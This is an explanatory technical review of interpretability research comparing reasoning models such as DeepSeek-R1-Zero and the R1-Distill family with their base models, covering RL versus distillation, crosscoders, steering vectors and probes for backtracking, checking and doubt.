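# What comparing reasoning models with their base models reveals about reinforcement learning

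## What is a reasoning model, and how is one compared with its base?

A reasoning model, which some papers call a "thinking model", is a large language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers make one by taking an ordinary language model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training it further on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. OpenAI launched the first, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that outsiders could examine them.

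The base model is the model before reasoning training. A reasoning model starts as an exact copy of its base, so any later differences between the two come from the training. Researchers call looking for these differences model diffing, after the way programmers review only the changed lines of code. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to an OpenAI team that proposed it in 2018.

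### Learning from a score and learning from a text

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the problems had answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with test cases. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for following a required format, but did not score the reasoning itself.

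The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns those rewards into an update by comparing the attempts with one another. Attempt *i*, with reward r_i, gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Ignoring layout, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts slightly more probable and those of the wrong ones slightly less, within limits on how much one step can change the model. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so this kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

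Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, accounted for this limit when they selected their data. They used a language model to estimate how often each problem gets solved, then removed problems that had a pass rate of zero or were too easy. They applied RL directly to the Qwen2.5 base models, with about 129,000 problems, 64 attempts per problem and a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adds a second network, the critic, which estimates at each token what the attempt's final reward will be. With their settings, a token's credit is the final reward minus that estimate. The critic distributes the reward across the tokens but adds no outside information about how to reason.

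Distillation does bring in such information. It trains a model to imitate reasoning text that a stronger model wrote, and is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict example texts. For the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, Guo and colleagues collected about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions written by a partly trained version of DeepSeek-R1. They sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only correct ones. They then trained smaller open models to predict this text token by token, going through it two or three times, and did no RL afterward.

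The training signal in RL carries far less information than the one in distillation. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps, and each attempt gave little more than a pass or a fail. The distillation set has about 4.3 billion tokens, and nearly every one is a specific target. The origin of the text probably matters more than the quantity. RL makes sentences that the model itself produced more or less likely, whereas distillation teaches the model the teacher's order of steps, its habit of checking results and its way of breaking off with "wait".

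That contrast needs two qualifications. First, what a model can produce by itself changes during training. In R1-Zero's output, the word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000, close to the point where DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. Second, a base model has already seen reasoning text in pretraining. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, as well as a great deal of worked mathematics and code. As a check, they ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that predates o1. It then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. RL can evidently work without o1-style text in the pretraining data, though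 that data presumably included many worked solutions written by people.

### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that has 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The vector passes through a series of layers (64 in QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion weights), and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Each layer has two main components. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its job as processing and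 enriching the information gathered by attention. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP components. Training changes them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the model reads. An activation is the vector the model computes with those weights for a particular token at a particular layer.

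Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 1,536, and at some token it was a = (2, 1, 0). A feature is a direction in this space that responds to one recognisable thing, perhaps doubt about the previous step. If the feature's direction is d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, its strength in this activation is the dot product, 0.6×2 + 0×1 + 0.8×0 = 1.2. While the model is writing, a researcher can add 5d = (3, 0, 4) to the activation. This gives (5, 1, 4) and raises the feature's strength to 0.6×5 + 0.8×4 = 6.2. The added vector is called a steering vector. If adding it makes the model start to reconsider its work, then the direction helps cause that behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

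### Three things to compare

The most direct way to compare the two models is to feed them the same text and look at their activations at the same layer and token. If each model wrote its own text, the differences in activation would reflect the different words. A researcher can subtract one activation from the other, or take a direction from the reasoning model and use it to steer the base model. Both methods work only if a given direction means roughly the same thing in both networks. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that it often does. Features learned from a base model largely carried over to its fine-tuned version.

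Researchers usually look for interpretable directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns an activation a into a list of feature strengths f_1, f_2 and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction d_i for each feature and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, â = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b, where b is a constant vector. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few of them. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and names it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, average the activations over whole sentences and allow only 5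 to 50 features. Instead of using a penalty, they keep only the K strongest features (a "Top-K" autoencoder). Small autoencoders find more consistent features. When they retrained one with 15 features from five random starting points, they could match 93.3% of the features between runs on average, compared with the roughly 30% that earlier work reported for large autoencoders.

A crosscoder extends the autoencoder to two models at once. It reads the activations of both and computes a single list of feature strengths, but it keeps two directions for each feature, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for rebuilding the fine-tuned model's. The lengths of the two directions then show which model uses the feature. Lindsey and colleagues compare them with a score that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*,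 write as

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖))

A feature with length 2.0 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base has Δ = 0.975, which marks it as specific to the tuned model. Equal lengths give Δ = 0.5, which marks a feature as shared. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base, only four to five thousand were classified as specific to each model. They present the result as preliminary, and the tuned model had general assistant training, not reasoning training in the sense used here.

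Crosscoders can also exaggerate how much is new in the trained model, which matters a great deal for reasoning models. The standard penalty applies separately to the length of each model's direction for a feature. If a concept is present in the base but weaker there, the penalty can shrink the base direction to zero, and the concept then looks new. The base model's half of the crosscoder can also rebuild the same concept from other features, since the penalty for doing so is no higher than for sharing one. Minder and colleagues checked for both errors in Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version, and found that they affected most of the features the standard crosscoder had assigned to the chat model alone. A variant that keeps only the strongest features across each batch of text, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma,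 Bricken and colleagues, reports that features exclusive to one model fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated things. The dictionary has limited room and a shared feature reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive feature has to represent more to reduce the error as much. Both studies concern chat-style tuning, but the faults come from the method and would affect any pair of models.

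The third thing to compare is the weights, which doesn't require running either model on text. One subtracts the base model's weights from the reasoning model's to see which have changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this and found that 86% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's weights were unchanged in R1-Zero. The subtraction shows where the weights changed and by how much, but not what the changes do, and even a small change can alter every activation downstream.

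### Which model had which training

Much of the evidence comes from four families of models. The last entry follows the model card of Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, which lists both supervised fine-tuning and RL. Venhoff and colleagues specify that the fine-tuning came before the RL and used reasoning demonstrations.

| Reasoning model | Base model | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Qwen2.5 of the same size | RL only |
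| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 671B | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math of the same size | Distillation only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B and 32B | Qwen2.5 of the same size | Distillation only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distillation only |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL |

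The names can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 is a different model from R1-Zero, and its developers alternated SFT and RL to train it. The R1-Distill models were not themselves trained with RL on reasoning problems. A "base" model is just the model that training started from, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (the B stands for billions of weights) had already been through instruction training when DeepSeek began.

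Many well-known findings about reasoning models come from the R1-Distill family, probably in part because a model with 1.5 or 8 billion weights is much easier to analyze than one with 671 billion. These findings may not hold for models trained by RL. For example, if a distilled model has an internal signal for doubt that its base lacks, it may have acquired that signal from the teacher's text. RL on the same base, without that text, might have relied on something the base already had.

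Models of all three kinds have been trained from Qwen2.5-32B, and their results differ by training method. Guo and colleagues measured 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after training it with RL alone and 72.6% after distillation. Part of that gap comes from their particular RL run, since Hu and colleagues report beating that run's score from the same base with a tenth of the training steps. Evidence from inside the models also points to a difference between the two methods. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models at moments picked out by the reasoning model, which closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for RL-trained pairs but only 11% for distilled ones.

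### New abilities or old ones

These comparisons are all meant to determine whether training added abilities that the base model lacked or taught it to use abilities it already had. Researchers call the second possibility elicitation. Guo and colleagues suggest both. They skipped supervised fine-tuning in the hope that unrestricted RL would bring out "novel reasoning capabilities", but they conclude that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

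If reinforcement learning elicits abilities the base model already has, directions for backtracking and checking should already exist in the base model and should steer it, and a well-built crosscoder should find few features unique to the reasoning model. The weights are less direct evidence, because a handful of changed numbers could in principle encode a new skill. The answer also depends on what counts as having an ability. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. Before this training, the model could already solve some of these problems some of the time, and it may have been able to solve many of the others too rarely for a handful of attempts to reveal it. Inspecting activations, features or weights cannot settle how low a success rate still counts as an ability.

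## Are the signals for backtracking, checking and doubt already in the base model?

If RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, the signals behind backtracking (abandoning or reconsidering a line of reasoning), checking and doubt should already be in the base model. The evidence is strongest for checking, which the same attention heads support in an RL-trained model and its base model, though this was shown on only one arithmetic puzzle. One base model has a direction in its activations related to backtracking, but pushing the model along that direction doesn't make it backtrack. There is little evidence about doubt, because the main studies that read confidence from activations used distilled models, instruction-tuned models or models whose earlier training is unclear.

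### A backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so their evidence concerns distillation. They had the distilled model reason through 300 prompts and asked GPT-4o to label the sentences where it backtracked. Then they ran both models over this same text, recorded the activations, and computed a steering vector for each model by a method called difference of means:

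v = MeanAct(D₊) − MeanAct(D)

D is the full set of reasoning traces (the texts the model wrote while reasoning) with a choice of token positions in each, and D₊ is the part of D tied to backtracking. MeanAct averages the activations over the chosen positions in each trace, then over the traces. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) before backtracking and (2, 1) overall. Then v = (3, 1) − (2, 1) = (1, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both averages, so v keeps only what differs before backtracking.

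Ward and colleagues tried taking activations from many positions and found that the vector worked best when they used those 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. A vector from that point has to capture something that comes before the word "wait" appears. Of the 32 layers, those around layer 10 gave the most effective vectors, for both the base model's and the distilled model's activations.

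They added each vector to each model's activations as it wrote and measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". The vector from the base model's activations made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as the vector from its own activations did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in this 4,096-dimensional space would nearly always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Some similarity is expected because the distilled model began as a copy of the base, but the result shows that distillation left this direction roughly unchanged.

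Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector simply raises the probability of "wait" directly. They multiplied it by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. The base-derived vector from layer 10 gave no noticeable boost to "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost such words, though they steered less well. The layer-10 vector also had a much larger effect than several other interventions, including adding the average activation, scaling up the existing activation, and adding vectors computed from sentences of deduction or problem set-up.

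Adding random noise to the activations also raised the share of "wait", though by less than the vector did, and the text stayed coherent. Ward and colleagues did not explain this. The distilled model may have learned to reconsider whenever its internal state is unusual. If so, part of the vector's effect would come from disturbing the activations, not from the vector's direction.

Counting the keyword is also a rough measure of backtracking. When the researchers read the sentences containing it, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o confirmed fewer, 63% without steering and 48% at a steering strength of 12. Strong steering seems to increase use of the keyword somewhat more than it increases backtracking.

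The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It is active throughout ordinary reasoning, often when no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes happens without it. Steering the model along it has no effect unless the steering is at least moderately strong. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They call their result an existence proof, and they tested only one pair of models.

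### What "repurposed" can mean

The paper's title says that fine-tuning repurposes something in the base model. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they think the direction represents some concept that can lead to backtracking. In their view, the base model already tracks this concept, but only the distilled model uses it to backtrack. They tested whether the concept was something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

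On this reading, training connected a signal already in the base model to a new response. That isn't elicitation in the full sense, because the base model has an ingredient of backtracking but may not be able to use it to backtrack. Later work did find features tied to hesitation, using transcoder adapters, which are sparse features trained to reproduce the change that fine-tuning made to a model's MLP layers.

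Alternatively, the connection may already have existed in the base model but been too weak to show. Steering the base model should then have produced at least some backtracking, but it produced none. However, the measure counts only "wait" and "hmm", and a base model may reconsider in other words. The failure of this one vector also doesn't show that base models are unresponsive to steering in general, since Venhoff and colleagues raised base models' accuracy by steering them at moments that a reasoning model picked out.

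It is also uncertain what the vector represents, because the base model was processing text that the distilled model had written. The vector could include anything that tends to distinguish the sentence before a reversal from other sentences, such as a tentative result, an arithmetic slip, or a phrase that often comes before "but" in ordinary writing. Tracking all of these would help a model predict the next word. The connection to "wait" could then have come directly from the teacher's text, and this experiment cannot show whether RL on Llama-3.1-8B would use the same direction.

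### How often base models reconsider on their own

Other base models do reconsider without steering. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base of R1-Zero. They searched the answers for 15 phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer contained self-reflection, and used each method to filter out the other's errors.

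Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, reflected on some problems. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base breaks off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to use "check again" and "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to pretraining data.

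The count is generous, however, because a problem qualified if at least one of its eight answers contained reflection. If each answer had only a 2% chance of containing it, about 15% of problems would still qualify (1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15). The result shows that the base model can reflect, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it does so in a single attempt.

What RL can do seems to depend partly on whether these behaviors are already within the base model's range. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran the same RL on two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Both models started out poor at it, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

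The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' answers: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four more often than the small Llama did. Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama, but still rarely backtracked. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B did not backtrack even under steering.

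To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before applying RL. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama caught up with Qwen. When they contained filler instead of reasoning, its accuracy stayed at about 30–35%. Solutions with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

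A further experiment used no Countdown examples. The researchers selected mathematical web text that showed the four behaviours, had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite it as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the resulting 8.3 million tokens. Llama again matched Qwen after RL, while similar text without the behaviours helped little.

Llama's failure without this help is evidence that RL, at least over a short run on a small model, strengthens habits that already appear in successful attempts rather than creating them. It isn't evidence that every base model has these habits, since in the successful Llama runs they came from supervised training on text that another model had written or rewritten.

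### Where the word "wait" comes from

Models seem to learn the word "wait", as distinct from the behaviour it signals, mainly by imitating reasoning text. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through 120 models and training checkpoints. These included 18 runs that applied RL directly to base models that almost never wrote it. In 17 of those runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens, even though accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning text, from bases without the word, adopted it.

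The table gives five of the models that Kou and colleagues measured.

| Reasoning model | Reasoning training | Accuracy before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | RL only | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation only | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
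| OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

General-Reasoner is the one exception among the 18 runs, and Kou and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's pretraining data had already made the behavior latent in its base model. The base versions of the last two models already wrote "wait" often. OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest case because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Its use of the word rose from 0.04 per thousand tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after "mid-training", a later stage whose data included reasoning traces, and RL then multiplied that rate.

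Some of the accuracy gains in the table have little to do with reasoning. Kou and colleagues note that Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scores low under the prompt template they used. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% on the same kind of test with DeepSeek's template and 69% when given the question alone.

These counts don't contradict Liu and colleagues, who found reflection in Qwen2.5 base models, because that study searched for other phrases. But they weaken the case for treating "wait" as a sign that RL has taught a model to reflect. DeepSeek-V3-Base occasionally wrote "wait" before RL, so the surge in R1-Zero's use of the word late in training looks more like an increase in a rare behavior than the start of a new one.

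Using a language model to count behaviours can give misleading results. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base and from the final RL checkpoint. The experts found that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One automated judge gave the opposite trend, with 26.0% for the base and 12.9% for the trained model, while a second judge roughly agreed with the experts. Gandhi and colleagues also used an automated judge to count the four behaviours, so their exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but their RL results do not depend on the judge.

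### Does reconsidering help?

In R1-Zero, reflection often doesn't improve accuracy, at least after training. Liu and colleagues took the problems on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with reflection to those without. On nearly half of the problems, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. This is only a correlation, and a model probably reflects more when an attempt is already going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is.

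Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", and it began using the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the model had stopped using the word, while its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A second run with a much higher length limit gave the same result, so pressure to write shorter answers doesn't explain the word's disappearance. At least for this model and training recipe, the accuracy gain didn't depend on the word.

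The searching itself can still be useful. On Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen begin with explicit checks, such as noting that a product was too high, and later drop the comments and just try combinations until one worked. Trial and error works better on Countdown than in most mathematics because testing a guess takes one line of arithmetic.

### Checking: the same heads before and after RL

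Countdown's simplicity makes it a good task for studying a model's internals. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown by RL, following the recipe for R1-Zero. The trained model lists its attempts one by one and marks each as a success or a failure. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it writes "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 (this works)". This format let them examine the activations at the point where the model is about to accept or reject an attempt.

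They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the model's activations whether an attempt had reached the target. Past the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90% accurate. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could also make the model accept a wrong attempt or reject a right one.

Lee and colleagues next looked for the components that carry out the comparison. Each attention layer has several heads, which draw information from different earlier tokens. The researchers found 33 heads, out of 576, that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct answer. Switching off these heads made the model reject correct answers almost every time and keep searching. Switching off just three heads in layer 17 had nearly the same effect.

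Lee and colleagues then repeated the test on the base model, Qwen2.5-3B. With five worked examples in the prompt to show it the format, it could solve Countdown puzzles in the same style. Switching off the 33 heads also disrupted its checking almost every time, counting the cases where it first rejected a correct answer and later accepted it. Switching off the three heads disrupted checking much less reliably. They suggest that RL strengthened a checking mechanism the base model already had and concentrated it in fewer heads.

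Of the three signals, checking has the best evidence that the ability already exists in the base model. The experiment compares an RL-trained model with its true base, and it intervenes on the mechanism instead of only observing it. But the 33 heads look up the target number, which a model needs in order to check its answer. Switching them off would disable almost any method of checking, including one the base model had picked up from the five examples. The smaller effect of the three heads in the base model is more informative, and it suggests that RL made a real change.

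The mechanism may also be specific to puzzles that state the answer the model must match. In most mathematics problems the model has to check its work against general knowledge, and Lee and colleagues say they can only guess how it does that. After the same kind of intervention, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger distilled model, usually rejected a correct answer at first, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. It evidently has other ways to check, but the experiment did not include its base, Qwen2.5-14B, so it is unknown whether the base has them too.

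### Doubt: signals that may not come from the base

Researchers can also use probes to look for a more general signal of whether the current answer is likely to be right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for it in five R1-Distill models and in QwQ-32B, which had supervised fine-tuning and then RL. They split each reasoning trace into chunks that each reached an intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict, from the activation at the end of a chunk, whether its answer was correct.

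The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, was above 0.7 throughout and above 0.9 for the 32B distilled model on AIME problems. Guessing would score 0.5. The models made poor use of this information. Stopping R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as the probe was confident enough saved about 24% of its tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

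Zhang and colleagues trained a similar probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found it much less accurate, which they take as a hint that long reasoning training strengthens the signal. The comparison cannot show whether the signal was already in the base model, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is not the base of the distilled model. Meta had given it instruction training, and it answered in its own short style, so the two probes worked from different text.

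In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found strong signals of error in models without reasoning training. Their probe predicted whether a finished solution was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe using only the activation after the first step reached 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the words of that step reached 0.59. So ordinary models carry information about their own errors that doesn't show in the text. But Yuan and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B only as "standard", so these could be base or instruction-tuned versions. They also wrongly call the distilled model RL-trained.

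Such a probe might be detecting hard problems rather than mistakes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) similarly notes that a label for the final answer does not show what kind of failure occurred or at which step. To test whether difficulty explained the probe's results, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong attempts scored 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for error in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They did not score higher in the distilled model, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

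Removing the error direction from the activations improved accuracy by at most 4 points and sometimes reduced it. Like the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B, the error direction carries information that does not seem to steer the model's behaviour.

Kou and colleagues tested doubt in a model that was certainly a base, the OLMo-3 base, by looking at what it wrote. They prepared partial solutions with correct steps, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both. The base wrote "wait" within two sentences 47.1% of the time after an error and 19.9% of the time without one. After RL the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

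d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The base could therefore already tell errors from correct steps to some degree, and RL sharpened the distinction while also making the model quicker to write "wait" after correct steps.

However, this base model's mid-training data included reasoning traces, from which it probably learned when to write "wait". The Qwen2.5 base models almost never write the word, so counting it would not show whether they have a signal for doubt.

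## Which internal features does reasoning training add?

The experiments on backtracking and checking started from a known behaviour and looked for its source in the base model. With crosscoders and related tools, researchers instead start by learning thousands of features from a pair of models, then look for those that only the reasoning model uses. In distilled models, this search has found features that promote "wait" and features that fire when the model expresses self-doubt. These features are a small part of what distillation changed, and some probably already existed in the base model or are less closely tied to reasoning than they first appeared. Nearly all the detailed work compares a distilled model with its base, so it shows the effects of imitating a teacher and gives little evidence about RL.

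### Features that seem unique to distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, each paired with its base. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and read activations from the middle of the network. Half of its 400 million tokens of text came from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and half from general sources. To rank the features by how far they belong to one model, they used the normalized relative norm (NRN):

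RDN = ‖d_reasoning‖₁ / ‖d_base‖₁

NRN = RDN / (1 + RDN)

Here d_reasoning and d_base are a feature's directions in the two models, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a direction's entries. If the sum is 2.0 in the reasoning model and 0.1 in the base model, the ratio RDN is 20 and the NRN is 20/21, or about 0.95. Equal sums give an NRN of 0.5, and a feature that only the base model uses scores near 0. NRN ranks features in nearly the same order as the Δ score of Lindsey and colleagues.

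Most features scored close to 0.5, and the counts fell off exponentially towards both ends. Baek and Tegmark had GPT-4o-mini label the 100 features at each extreme. Near the distilled end, it identified a self-reflection feature, which fired when the model had just reached a result and was about to question it, and a verification feature, which fired when the model was checking an answer against the problem.

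The average score was highest for the 14B pair, which they take as a sign that larger distilled models may develop more features of their own. But an average can rise without any new features. Minder and colleagues found that their chat-tuned model had larger activations overall than its base, which slightly raised every feature's score. The difference could also come from the starting models, since the 14B model started from the general Qwen2.5 and the two smaller ones from versions already specialised in mathematics.

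To test whether the features affect the models' output, Baek and Tegmark collected those that fired on words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "However". They switched off the most frequently active ones with an NRN above 0.5 and measured the change in the score each model gave to the word. The distilled models' scores fell sharply, while the base models' scores barely moved. The test is biased towards this result, because a feature with an NRN above 0.5 by definition has a larger direction in the distilled model, so switching it off removes more from that model.

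Steering gave more direct evidence. Adding a single feature's direction to a distilled model made it keep rechecking its answer to "What is 5-1?". Steering with another feature cut a rambling answer about the sequence 16, 32, 48 to a few lines. Baek and Tegmark could not make the base model correct itself more by steering, although some of the features most specific to the base model also fired on reasoning text. They suspect that these features only detect the word "wait" in the base model.

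The sparsity penalty in these crosscoders can make a concept that both models share look unique to the reasoning model, by shrinking the base model's direction for that concept to zero.

Minder and colleagues devised a check called latent scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the tuned model and finds the multiple β_base that best accounts for the base model's activations. It finds β_tuned for the tuned model in the same way, and then divides:

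ν = β_base / β_tuned

A ratio of β_base to β_tuned near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. If a supposedly new feature had β_base = 0.6 and β_tuned = 1.0, the base model would already have it at 60% of its strength in the tuned model. Minder and colleagues report similar problems in models fine-tuned with RL for reasoning. Their paper appeared a month after Baek and Tegmark's, so the self-reflection and verification features did not go through this check.

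### Features active just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked only for features that affect the word "wait". They trained a crosscoder on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, also with 32,768 features and the same kind of penalty. The reasoning model is again a distilled one, and this is the pair in which Ward and colleagues found the backtracking direction derived from the base model.

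They cut 620 reasoning traces off just before the first "wait" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of that word coming next. If the probability is 0.30 normally and 0.22 with a feature set to zero, the feature's contribution is 0.08. A negative contribution means that the feature makes the word less likely. Testing every feature on every trace would take more than 20 million runs of the model, so they used a linear approximation, which multiplies the feature's strength by its direction and by the gradient of the probability. They then studied the 50 features that promoted "wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

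None of the 50 promoters was exclusive to the base model. Features exclusive to the distilled model were more common among the suppressors than among the promoters. Troitskii and colleagues conclude that distillation devotes many features to suppressing "wait" as well as to promoting it, though they warn that the split into shared and exclusive features is unreliable for the reasons Minder and colleagues gave. A feature may also end up among the suppressors simply because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so any feature that makes "Therefore" more likely will make "wait" less likely.

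The promoters mostly fired on words like "wait" and "But" in passages of backtracking. The suppressors were more varied. One fired on the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning, and another fired on final answers. When Troitskii and colleagues steered the distilled model along the suppressors, it sometimes went back to its first approach, drifted into irrelevant recollections, or repeated that it didn't know. Strong steering along many of the promoters produced only "wait wait wait". All these examples come from a single problem, about finding three primes that add up to 100.

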